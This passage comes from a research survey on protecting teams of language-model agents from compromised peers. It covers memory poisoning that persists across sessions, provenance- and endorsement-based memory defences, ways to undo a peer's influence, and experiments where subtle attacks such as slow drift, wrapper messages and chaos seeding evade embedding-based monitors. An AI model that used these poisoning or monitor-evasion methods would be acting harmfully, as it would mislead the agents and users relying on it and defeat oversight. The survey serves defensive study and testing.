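An agent that has stopped listening to a compromised peer may still have that peer's claims in memory. Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions, so a claim received once can affect decisions for months.

### One message, many retrievals

The agent in the earlier example puts a claim at −4.60 in log-odds. A peer sends it one note supporting the claim, and the agent saves the note. If the agent retrieves the note once per session and adds 0.1 to the log-odds each time, as if the note were fresh evidence, the claim reaches even odds after 46 sessions. A limit on incoming messages would apply to the note only once, when it arrived.

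Copied notes speed this up. If the agent writes a new note for each one it retrieves, and retrieves all of them in the next session, the additions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The claim then passes even odds in the sixth session. Agents do copy notes in practice, though the number won't double so regularly.

A running account of each peer's influence can handle this if the agent knows who supplied the note, but memory software often loses that information when it merges notes to save space. If a compromised peer wrote 10% of the notes and each summary combines five notes picked at random, 41% of the summaries draw on at least one of that peer's notes. If the software then merges the summaries five at a time, the share rises to 93%.

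### How far one planted text travels

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single hostile text spreads through five open-source memory systems. An agent worked through ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added the text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They checked whether the memory stored the text, whether later sessions retrieved it, and whether the agent did what the adversary wanted.

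The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 task series, each within one subject area. An optimiser had tuned the planted text to each memory system. The last column shows how often, when the agent retrieved hostile content in a later task, some of that content came from entries written or altered after the first session.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Series with at least one such task | Retrievals that included later copies |
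|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 71% | 63% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 30% | 37% |

Before tuning, the attack affected 8% to 21% of later tasks. Stored text did not always have an effect. Graphiti stored the text in every tuned run, but its searches often left it out because they return relations between facts rather than whole episodes.

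In longer series that mixed subjects, the effect faded over time in four of the systems. In Letta, which includes its core memory in every session, the attack persisted in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

Filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand weakened the attack. Letta then showed no effect, and the other systems carried out the attack in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. Memora had the 5.3% rate, but it carried out the attack at least once in 45% of the series.

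Yang and colleagues planted an explicit instruction once, and left repeated poisoning and defences to future work. Their results show how long one successful update can last, but not how the effects of many small updates would add up.

### A weight set by the source

Singh limits stored influence through the weight of each report. His memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each report has a reliability r, the lower of the trust in the channel it came through and the confidence of its wording. If there are only two possible values, a report changes the log-odds of the value it supports by

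ln(r/(1 − r))

A report with a reliability of 0.95 adds 2.94. One with a reliability of 0.2 subtracts 1.39, so it counts as evidence against the reported value.

This explains the main result. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an adversary then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2, but the false value never replaced the established one. A memory that kept the latest report adopted the false value after one false report, and a memory that followed the majority adopted it after ten. Judging reports by their wording also failed immediately, because the confidence estimator gave assertively worded falsehoods an average score of 0.96.

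According to Singh, the protection holds for any number of reports if the channel's trust is at most 0.5, and fails above about 0.55. Given enough reports, though, any trust above 0.5 is too high. A report at 0.55 adds only 0.20, but 59 of them outweigh four trusted reports at 0.95.

The safe level also appears to depend on the number of possible values. The published formula divides 1 − r among the alternatives, so with three possible values, a report with r = 0.4 assigns 0.4 to the value it asserts and 0.3 to each of the other two, which still favours the asserted value. Giving untrusted channels no weight would be safer.

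The cap limits each report but not a source's total influence, and a team would normally assign its own members trust above 0.5. Limiting a compromised peer therefore still requires a cumulative budget.

The protection also reduces accuracy when honest sources use poorly trusted channels. When correct updates came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy on conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54%. All these tests used synthetic data and trust levels fixed in advance. The attack's success also returned to 100% when a trusted tool repeated the false reports, unless the software gave the repeated reports the trust level of their original source.

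### Limits on what a memory may authorise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a system that limits an agent's actions rather than its beliefs. When the agent saves an entry, a monitor outside the language model records where it came from. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes may inform such an action but not justify it, and untrusted outside content has no authority. Anything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, however the agent rewords it.

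If an untrusted entry suggests a payee, for example, the agent may pay only if two independent trusted sources support that payee or the user approves the exact payment. A thousand notes from one source still count as at most one vote, so the rule limits each source's total influence on actions, however long it keeps adding notes.

Louck tested this on eight language models. In some attacks, the origin of the hostile text was unclear because the agent had summarised it, a trusted tool had repeated it, or several planted entries appeared to agree.

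| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success with an obscured origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging an entry's content | 0% | 68% |
| Following records of what each entry derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

The competing defences are Louck's own versions of published designs. Binding authority to origin blocked no legitimate action that had the required support, but legitimate actions without that support needed the user's confirmation.

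The formal guarantee is based on a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Software checked all 3,270 states the model can reach. A further machine check and an argument by hand extend the result towards unlimited use. These results all depend on the monitor labelling origins correctly.

The most relevant test for a team was the one in which trusted sources were compromised. Attacks through one compromised source failed, while attacks through two independent ones succeeded in 67% of runs. Requiring three supporting sources stopped the two-source attacks. Attacks through two compromised sources with the same upstream provider also failed, because the monitor counted them as one source.

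The system does not stop untrusted entries from changing what the agent believes or says, and it does not cover memory shared between agents. It checks the value used in an action, such as the payee, so a slow change in the agent's view of whether or when to pay could probably get past it.

### A budget measured in bytes

Small devices have to discard memories anyway, which gives them an opportunity to discard the suspicious ones. CURATOR, which Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forget to Improve*, gives each entry the score

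(expected usefulness − λ × expected harm)/size in bytes

The agent keeps the highest-scoring entries that fit into its memory, and uses related scores to decide what to send to peers and what to accept from them. The parameter λ sets how much estimated harm counts in the scoring. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, which rises if an entry came from outside, resembles an instruction, or has repeatedly reinforced itself across sessions.

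Without the provenance term, attacks through planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time, because the entries looked useful. With it, none succeeded, whether the researchers planted two entries or fifteen. In a simulated group of agents, the share of poisoned entries that agents passed on to peers fell from 73% to 3%. Among three real devices connected by radio, attacks through shared memory succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 66% when the devices shared everything.

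An adversary who could make an entry look like the agent's own work did better, but succeeded only 30% of the time with fifteen entries. The provenance term also reduced the presence of poison already in memory to a fifth within three rounds.

CURATOR caps the size of the whole memory and judges entries one at a time, but it sets no limit for each source. Bytes are also a poor measure of influence, since a very short note can reverse a decision. The provenance term admits peer entries that neither resemble instructions nor reinforce themselves, so it could admit a compromised peer's slightly slanted observations, which Wu and colleagues did not test. The receiver also relies on the sender's estimate of an entry's usefulness, which a compromised peer could inflate.

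### Shared entries that need endorsements

*PerMIT* goes further than Louck's monitor by hiding untrusted memory from the agent. The agent sees only a placeholder until the user or an automated verifier confirms the exact content. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later makes an agent leak private data, attacks on four undefended models succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the memory system. No attack succeeded when a language model verified the content, but these verifiers rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

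When many users share a memory, their confirmations of an entry add up. In the example setting, an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks after ten endorsements, and each identity counts only once per entry. If a reviewer rejects the entry before then, promotion stops until a panel of 31 has voted. Twenty votes in favour reinstate the entry, and twelve against remove it.

Suppose honest reviewers each catch poison 60% of the time, and the adversary controls two identities, one of which can sit on the panel. A poisoned entry has a 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, chance of getting past eight honest reviewers without a dispute. To win a panel vote, it needs at least 19 of 30 honest votes, which has a probability of 0.83%. These probabilities add up to a limit of 0.90% per attempt. In five billion simulated attempts, no strategy exceeded the corresponding limit. The proof of this limit was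 done by hand, and the machine-checked proofs cover only the single-user system.

The calculation treats honest reviewers' errors as largely independent. If all reviewers ran the same model and missed the same 40% of poisoned entries, the chance of promotion would be close to 40% instead of 0.90%. The risk also rose in the simulations when errors were correlated.

The limit applies to a single attempt to promote one entry, not to all attempts over time. If attempts succeeded independently at the maximum rate, an adversary would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 77 attempts. A lifetime cap of ten attempts across all the adversary's identities would keep the total chance of success below 9%.

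*PerMIT* also acknowledges that an agent can combine separately approved values without anyone reviewing the combination, and leaves joint review to future work. A peer that spreads one misleading conclusion across many individually acceptable entries would exploit this gap.

### Subtracting a peer's contributions

Any of these defences can let some manipulation through, so an agent also needs a way to undo influence it has already accepted. In a network that only averages numbers, a node can undo it exactly using trustworthy average consensus, a method Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García published in 2023. Each node keeps running totals of what it has sent to and received from each neighbour. If it later judges a neighbour malicious, it subtracts what it received from that neighbour and adds back what it sent.

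For example, honest nodes A and B start at 0 and 6 and must compute their average, 3. Node C is malicious. In each round, every node is supposed to keep a third of its value and send a third to each of the other two. C instead sends 4 to each of them every round, as if its value were always 12.

| | A's value | B's value | A's net receipts from C | B's net receipts from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
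| After round 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| After subtracting C | 2 | 4 | | |

If A and B only stopped listening to C after the second round, they would stay at 8. Subtracting their net receipts returns them to 2 and 4, and further averaging then brings them to 3.

The subtraction still works if A and B identify C at different times. If only A subtracts C's contribution after round 2, B passes some of C's influence on to A in round 3, leaving A at 4 and B at 7.33. When B subtracts the 5.33 that came from C, it drops to 2, and the two values again add up to 6. Nobody has to trace what reached A through B, because exchanges between A and B never change their total. Only exchanges with C can change it, and the running sums record all of those.

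The method requires that every honest node eventually identify its malicious neighbours correctly and that the honest nodes remain connected to one another.

### Why a conclusion cannot be subtracted

An agent that stores a belief as log-odds outside its language model can apply the same method to that belief by subtracting everything the peer's messages added.

The result is no longer exact if the peer's messages affected how the agent treated other messages. For instance, the protocol Xu describes refuses reports that differ from the agent's state by more than 0.50. Suppose a hostile peer moves an agent from 0 to 0.40, and an honest but mistaken peer then reports 0.80. The report is now close enough for the agent to accept, so the agent moves 15% of the way towards it, to 0.46. Subtracting the hostile peer's 0.40 leaves the agent at 0.06, although without the hostile peer it would have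 refused the mistaken report and stayed at 0.

Almost everything a language model does depends on earlier text. A peer's false claim about a faulty valve can change which sensor the agent checks, how it interprets the reading, and what it asks a colleague. The agent's final conclusion contains no number that measures how much the peer influenced it.

### Deleting what came from the peer

The simplest alternative is to delete the peer's entries and everything derived from them. This avoids repeating any work but requires a complete record of which entries were derived from which. In the MemoryDojo tests, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained hostile content included later copies, which would have remained if only the original entries had been deleted.

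Louck's tests of derivation records suggest how often such a search could fail. When the agent had reworded an entry and the record was inconclusive, a defence that trusted the entry by default let 78% of attacks through. A stricter version blocked all of these attacks, but also blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive record. Both versions missed most hostile content that a trusted tool had repeated. Deletion based on the same records would likewise mean either leaving copies behind or removing honest entries.

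Thorough deletion can also destroy most of the memory. In the example with two rounds of merging, it would remove 93% of the top-level summaries, though the peer wrote only 10% of the original notes. A system that keeps the original notes can rebuild the summaries without the peer's contribution, but this requires storage and new calls to the model.

A system with shared memory may deliberately keep some copies of a removed entry. When a panel in *PerMIT* removes an entry from the shared store, users who have personally confirmed it keep their approval. To undo its influence on them, the system would have to tell them about the removal and have them review the entry again.

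### Replaying from a checkpoint

The agent can also restore a saved state from before the manipulation and reprocess everything since then except the compromised peer's messages. This removes influence that deletion leaves behind, such as a changed interpretation of an honest report.

Replaying structured beliefs can take very little computation. Nous stores each change to a belief with the probabilities before and after and the text that caused it. If the log also included every source, software could recompute the belief without one peer's reports, using a few arithmetic steps per remaining report. This would work even where subtracting the peer's past changes doesn't, for example in Nous, where unused beliefs gradually fade towards uncertainty.

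Replaying a language model's work means running the model again. If ten agents have each taken 300 steps since the checkpoint, a full replay takes 3,000 steps. Replaying only the target takes 300, but it reuses the recorded messages from honest peers, which may reflect what the compromised peer told them. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a replay can turn out differently each time. The result is a state the agent could have reached without the compromised peer, but not necessarily the one it would have reached.

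Gradual manipulation makes replays long, because it may be unclear when the manipulation began. Saved states have to cover at least the longest time that detection can take. The weakest pushes take the longest to detect, so they would require the longest replays.

A replay also can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. It has to run with real actions switched off and use recorded tool results, which may not exist if the agent now makes different choices. For actions that are hard to reverse, Louck recommends requiring more than two independent supporters, or the user's approval for the most serious ones.

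## What tests with compromised peers have measured

Most of the evidence for cumulative limits comes from proofs, simulations and worked examples. Researchers have also put compromised peers into teams of language-model agents, but these tests are short and their results depend heavily on what the researchers varied and recorded.

### What a test has to vary and record

A test of gradual manipulation needs many rounds and has to record displacement as well as the attack success rate. For example, the agent that puts the odds against a claim at 99 to 1 and receives twelve small messages in favour of it, one per round, changes its answer after the twelfth. After ten rounds, its confidence in the claim has risen from 1% to 37%, but it still rejects the claim. A test that stopped there and recorded only the agent's answer would count the attack as a failure.

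The number of compromised peers matters as much as the number of rounds. For that claim, budgets of 1.5 held against three compromised peers but failed against four, so a test with only one or two would have made the defence look safe. The most useful figure is the smallest number of compromised peers at which the defence fails.

Results from one network or one kind of adversary may not apply to another. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, the adversary did far more damage at the hub of a star network than on a leaf, and fixed trust scores backfired once the adversary could recognise the warm-up questions.

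Every test also needs runs without an adversary, because an agent that ignored its peers would resist every attack but be useless in a team. Researchers should count indecision as a separate outcome, because if they counted only accepted wrong answers, a defence that just stopped the agent from deciding would look safe. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader receives wrong advice from an advisor and either rejects it, accepts it or reaches no decision.

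A defence can pass every run of a small test and still fail often enough for an adversary to succeed by trying repeatedly. A defence that fails in 5% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent runs without a failure, so 60 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs. Against a defence that fails 5% of the time, an adversary who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

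### Messages that resemble honest ones

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, tested defences that work much like a distance gate. These defences turn each message into a vector and remove messages or agents that look unusual. One, G-Safeguard, uses a neural network that also accounts for who talks to whom. Another, GUARDIAN, tracks how exchanges change from round to round.

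Zhang and colleagues first prove that such a detector must leave some room for an adversary. Suppose the detector accepts any message with a score of at least zero, every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The detector then accepts every message within a distance of

γ/L

from an honest one. With γ = 0.5 and L = 2, that distance is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector trained on crude attacks, which look very different from honest messages, tends to have a large γ. It can therefore have a perfect record in training and still accept a wide range of subtle attacks.

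They tested three such attacks. In slow drift, each message stays close both to what the honest agents currently write and to the attacker's previous message. In the wrapper attack, most of the message is ordinary and a short part is misleading. In chaos seeding, the attacker provokes disagreement among the honest agents, so their messages differ more and an unusual one stands out less. They compared these with an overt attack, in which the attacker argues confidently for the wrong answer throughout.

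The table gives the percentage of correct answers for teams running LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-based filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Overt | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
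| Chaos seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

Without a defence, the team lost 28 percentage points under slow drift and 44 under the overt attack. But the two older defences helped much less against slow drift. G-Safeguard recovered 21 points under the overt attack and only 7 under slow drift. GUARDIAN recovered 13 points under the overt attack, but under slow drift the team did 4 points worse with it than with no defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these detectors sometimes remove honest messages and leave the attacker's in place.

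Even so, accuracy with G-Safeguard was about the same under both attacks, so an adversary facing it would have gained almost nothing from slow drift. The wrapper attack was much more effective against G-Safeguard, reducing accuracy to 30.2%.

Averaged over the three subtle attacks, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini each lost less than half as much accuracy on MMLU as LLaMA-3.1-8B when undefended. Qwen3-4B fell from 79.0% to 68.1% and GPT-4o-mini from 76.4% to 64.5%. Defences such as G-Safeguard can work against subtle messages in some settings. On school mathematics problems, G-Safeguard raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy under attack from 80.6% to 89.3%, close to its 91.2% without an attack.

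A gate strict enough to reject most of the attacker's slow-drift messages would also reject many honest disagreements. Under slow drift, the average cosine distance between the attacker's messages and honest ones was 0.176, compared with 0.152 between honest agents that disagreed with one another. Even the overt messages averaged 0.236, which would pass the 0.25 threshold in Xu's protocol, though distances from different text encoders are not strictly comparable.

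### Confidence as a second signal

Zhang and colleagues propose filtering messages by how certain the language model was of each word as it wrote them. A controller averages the uncertainty over the least certain words in a message. It either withholds low-confidence messages or sends them to the receiver with the score and an instruction to discount them. Under slow drift, this kept accuracy at 62.8%, about five points below its level without an attack.

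None of the three attacks was designed to defeat this filter. The attacker had to keep its messages close in meaning to honest ones, but it did not try to keep the model's confidence high. The confidence scores also come from the compromised agent's own language model. The controller could read them directly in the experiments, but an adversary that runs its own model could report false ones. A receiver could instead score the text with a model it controls, but the study did not test this.

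Both signals weakened as the discussion went on. The values in the next table are averages over the subtle attacks. They appear to be the chance that a detector ranks a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Round | Text vectors, no filtering | Confidence, no filtering | Text vectors, low-confidence messages withheld | Confidence, low-confidence messages withheld |
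|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Honest agents repeat parts of what the attacker wrote, so their messages come to resemble the attacker's. By the third round, a detector without filtering could hardly tell them apart. Withholding suspicious messages from the start made the messages converge more slowly. Under the overt attack, both signals stayed at 0.86 or higher.

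Mixing was faster in dense networks, and the attack succeeded more often. It succeeded in 16% of cases when each possible link existed with a probability of 0.1, in 28% when the probability was 0.5, and in 48% when the network was fully connected. In a star network it succeeded in 22% of cases, but the paper does not specify whether the attacker was the hub or a leaf.

The study tests evasion much more thoroughly than accumulation. The paper does not report how many agents, attackers or rounds the experiments used. Its round-by-round results and its illustration of slow drift each cover three rounds. In the one published example of the instructions for a subtle attacker, the agent supports the wrong answer from the first round and only its confidence grows.

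Small pushes have little time to add up in three rounds, which may be why slow drift did less damage than the overt attack. In the gradual attack on network coordinates by Chan-Tin and colleagues, a two-hour test would have measured only about half the error that had built up after 14 hours.

### Peers that turn hostile partway through

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of compromised peers more than the other studies did. An agent running GPT-4.1-nano answered 70.6% of MMLU questions correctly by itself, but only 37.3% after it read a message from one compromised peer. When it heard from six peers, the honest ones limited the damage.

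| Compromised peers among six senders | Correct on MMLU | Correct on OpenBookQA (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 53.5% |

On MMLU, two compromised peers among six did far less harm than one compromised peer did when there were no honest peers. A test with a single sender measures how persuasive a message is, but it poorly predicts the message's effect in a team.

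In the main experiments, six agents worked together for four rounds, and two, three or four of them turned hostile without warning in the third or fourth. TodyComm, the defence, redraws the network after every round. It

1. updates a record of each agent, based on its latest answer, how far that answer has moved from the agent's first one, and how it compares with its neighbours' answers;
2. turns the record into a score between 0 and 1;
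3. drops the agents with low scores and links the highest-scoring pairs;
4. weights the agents' votes by their scores after the last round.

A small neural network does the scoring. It is trained on whether the team's final answers were correct, so it doesn't need labels showing which agents were compromised.

The table shows the average accuracy over five sets of questions. AgentPrune, one of the methods Fan and colleagues used for comparison, removes links during training and then keeps the network fixed.

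| Compromised agents out of six | Everyone linked | AgentPrune | TodyComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.9% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 60.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 55.8% | 73.4% |

When the number of compromised agents rose from two to four, TodyComm's score fell by less than six points, while AgentPrune's fell by 21. But on medical questions with two compromised agents, TodyComm scored 61.0%, and the best of the other methods scored 67.0%.

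A defence that survives a hostile majority needs information that the majority can't corrupt. TodyComm gets it from the early rounds, when every agent is still honest. When Fan and colleagues removed the comparison between an agent's current answer and its first one, accuracy on MMLU with four compromised agents fell from 64.7% to 53.3%.

This defence works against a peer that suddenly changes sides, but a peer that had pushed for the same conclusion since its first message would look consistent. The experiments did not include such a peer, so they provide little evidence about gradual manipulation.

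Another comparison in the paper deserves little weight. A version that knew which agents were honest, but had not learned how to link them, scored 49.7% with four compromised agents. Fan and colleagues say this is because the two remaining honest agents often disagree and the system then picks an answer at random. But picking at random between two agents that are each right 70.6% of the time would still give the right answer 70.6% of the time. The score is close to the chance that both agents are right, which suggests that the test counted disagreements as errors.

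Fan and colleagues also tested a "budget", which limits how many links an agent may have. With four compromised agents, allowing each agent one incoming and one outgoing link raised accuracy on MMLU from 64.7% to 70.6% and on OpenBookQA from 80.5% to 83.5%. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.5%. The MMLU gain is nine questions out of 153. With so few questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of more than seven points either way, so part of the gain may be luck.

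A cap on links limits how many agents a peer can reach directly in a round, but a compromised peer with a single link could still use it in every round. A cumulative budget limits the total amount a peer can move each of those agents.

A learned defence can also do worse against attacks that differ from those it was trained on. In one test with Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues trained TodyComm on different questions, with fewer compromised agents and a different kind and timing of attack. It scored 45.1% on MMLU when about 70% of the agents were compromised, compared with 60.1% after training on the same questions and kind of attack, with four of six agents compromised. TodyComm did much better under other mismatched combinations, so a designer would have to test several.

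### False claims that honest agents repeat

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tracked false claims through teams of six agents built from three language models. The agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Software split their answers into individual claims, which an automated verifier checked.

In one attack, a single compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round. In another, two compromised agents made false claims that supported each other. A third attack biased the verifier. The table shows the share of false claims when the team had no defence.

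| Round | No attack | One compromised agent | Two compromised agents | Biased verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 16.4% |

The single compromised agent introduced its claims at the start, but the share of false claims kept rising for four more rounds, presumably because honest agents repeated them and drew conclusions from them. A budget that counted each repetition against the agent that sent it would attribute much of this growth to honest peers.

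Two compromised agents did less harm than one, but they also introduced fewer false claims (2,185 compared with 2,720). The comparison therefore can't show what a second compromised agent adds. A test that varies the number of compromised peers should hold constant what each may send.

In a separate set of runs without a defence, Jamshidi found that the share of false claims rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. Abedini and colleagues found that larger teams did better when they added only honest agents. The results may differ because some of the agents Jamshidi added were compromised, but Jamshidi does not state how many were.

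Jamshidi's defence reduces an agent's weight according to H, the share of its claims that the verifier judged false:

weight = 1/(1 + λH)

The constant λ sets how strongly false claims count. If H exceeds a threshold (20% in the main setting), the system excludes the agent. These measures and the verification of claims together cut the overall share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. With ten rounds instead of five, the share was 16.1% without the defence and 8.9% with it.

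The defence applies its limit to each round separately and keeps no running total. If a compromised agent made ten claims a round and two were false, H would be exactly 20%, so the system would never exclude it. After 50 rounds the agent would have introduced 100 false claims, and its weight would be the same as after the first.

With a stricter threshold of 10%, the share of false claims fell to 6.1%, but the system excluded an average of 1.9 of the six agents, and accuracy was 84.1% instead of 86.7%.

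The verifier also has to be reliable. It agreed with human judges on 92.7% of a sample of 1,000 claims. When Jamshidi corrupted 30% of the verifier's decisions, the share of false claims rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence.

The paper's exact figures are uncertain because its tables are inconsistent. For the same attack with two compromised agents and no defence, one table gives an accuracy of 90.3% and another gives 81.7%.

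### Persuasive peers

A compromised peer can mislead a group through persuasive argument alone. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one adversarial agent into debates among language models. Its coherent, confident but misleading arguments lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or debate rounds did not reliably help, and neither did simple defensive instructions.

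Generating several candidate arguments and using the best one usually improves answers, as does retrieving documents to support an argument. Both techniques could also make the attack more effective, because they can make a flawed argument seem more credible, even when the retrieved documents are poor. This is a problem for any budget that depends on a language model's assessment of a message, because whatever makes the message persuasive to the agent could also persuade the model that measures how much of the budget the message uses.

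Susceptibility also differs between models. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models which reason at length before answering hold their initial beliefs more firmly, and that they become much more persuasive when they share that reasoning with their peers. A compromised peer of this kind could therefore be both hard to correct and unusually influential.

Honest peers differ widely in influence too. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses from plant photographs, and the researchers counted how often an agent cited a peer's reasoning when it changed its verdict. Agents credited GPT-4.1 with 899 changes, Grok-4.20-Fast with 446 and Qwen-VL with 155. Grok was among the least accurate and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases.

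None of the agents in that debate was compromised. If each credited change had drawn the same amount from an influence budget, GPT-4.1 would have used up its budget almost six times as fast as Qwen-VL. Before deciding what counts as suspicious, a designer needs to know how much influence varies among honest agents, and can learn this only from runs without an adversary.

### What security costs in cooperation

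*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents that worked towards shared goals while an attacker controlled one of them. Malicious instructions spread between agents and reached some that the compromised agent had never contacted directly.

The researchers tried two forms of a general safety instruction and two forms of "vaccination", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious input safely. These defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but tended to make the agents less cooperative. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for this trade-off between control and collaboration.

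Filtering out honest messages did little measurable harm in the question-answering studies. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B teams that were not under attack scored slightly higher on MMLU with confidence-based filtering than without it. This may be because an agent can often answer a multiple-choice question without help, so it loses little when a filter removes an honest message. The harm should be greater when each agent holds information that the others need.

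The attack Peigné and colleagues studied also differs from gradual manipulation, because the harmful instruction is explicit and one successful message can be enough. Their results are most useful as a warning about the drawbacks of general suspicion. A cumulative budget might have smaller drawbacks, since it leaves a peer's early messages alone, or larger ones, since it eventually silences honest peers too.

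Other benchmarks, including Boiling the Frog (May 2026) and the objective-drifting part of AgentLAB (February 2026), put a single agent under sustained pressure. They help show whether an agent's goals hold over many steps, but because they test only one agent, they can't show how colluding peers or earned trust would change the outcome. MemoryDojo followed one planted text across many sessions and also did not test repeated small updates from a peer.

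### A test for cumulative budgets

A direct test of a cumulative budget could use ten agents, with zero to four of them compromised, and run for 50 rounds. That is five times as long as the longest discussions that Abedini and colleagues or Jamshidi ran.

The task should require cooperation. The researchers could give each agent a different part of the evidence about a set of claims, so that the team can work out the truth only by sharing. Some honest agents should start with a mistaken belief, because a good influence budget has to let peers correct such mistakes.

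Each agent keeps a separate account for each peer on each claim. If budgets never refill, the theory predicts the following for a belief held at odds of 99 to 1 (log-odds of 4.60).

| Budget per peer | Largest displacement with two compromised peers | With four | Fewest peers that can overturn the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 2 |

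The last column also applies to honest peers, so correcting an equally strong wrong belief takes five of them at a budget of 1.0. The test would show whether real teams come close to these figures.

Two further settings would make the comparison complete. One has a per-update limit and no budget. The other has a budget of 1.0 that refills by 0.05 a round. Two compromised peers with refilling budgets could then cause a displacement of up to

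2 × (1.0 + 0.05 × T)

after T rounds. After ten rounds this is 3.0, and the belief survives. It reaches 4.60 after 26 rounds, so a ten-round test would wrongly suggest that the refills are harmless.

The adversary should know the per-update limit, the size of every budget, the refill rate and how much budget each compromised peer has left. It should also be able to practise on separate questions and use its most successful approach in the test. Runs in which it knows nothing about the budgets would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

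The researchers should run each setting in a fully connected network and in a star. The star is a hard case for influence budgets because the hub passes on everyone else's findings. If the leaves count all of those findings against the hub, even an honest hub soon uses up its budget. Counting each finding against its named origin is safe only if the leaves can verify that origin.

For every question, the researchers would

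1. run the team several times without the compromised peers, to find where each honest agent ends up and how much this varies by chance;
2. run it with the compromised peers;
3. ask a copy of each honest agent for the probability of every claim after each round, so that the question does not affect the discussion;
4. record every charge and every message that the budget reduced or refused;
5. calculate displacement as the difference in log-odds between the two kinds of run.

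In the first step, the runs used for comparison omit the compromised peers rather than replace them with honest ones. Honest peers would add evidence, so the difference between the two sets of runs would also include the effect of losing that evidence.

Chance variation limits how small a displacement the test can detect. If an honest agent's final log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over 60 independent pairs reduces this to about 0.09, which is precise enough to distinguish budgets of 1.0 and 1.5.

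The recorded charges help explain why a defence failed. If three compromised peers overturn a belief and their recorded charges are 6.0, the budget was too large. If the charges are only 2.0 but the agent's belief moved by 5.0, some of the influence was not charged to those peers. It may have reached the agent through honest peers or stored notes, or the method for measuring charges may be inaccurate, and changing the size of the budget would not fix either problem.

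Researchers measure how much the budget hinders honest peers by running teams with no compromised members, with and without the budget. The main measures are how many mistaken beliefs the team corrects, how many rounds this takes, and how often the budget blocks a true and useful message. The researchers should also report which peers use up their budgets first, since the crop-disease debate suggests it will be the persuasive ones, whether or not they are accurate.

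Six budget settings, five numbers of compromised peers and two networks make 60 combinations. A run with ten agents and 50 rounds has 500 turns, so 60 runs of each combination would take 1.8 million turns, and 300 runs of each would take 9 million. These totals exclude the comparison runs and the questions to copies.

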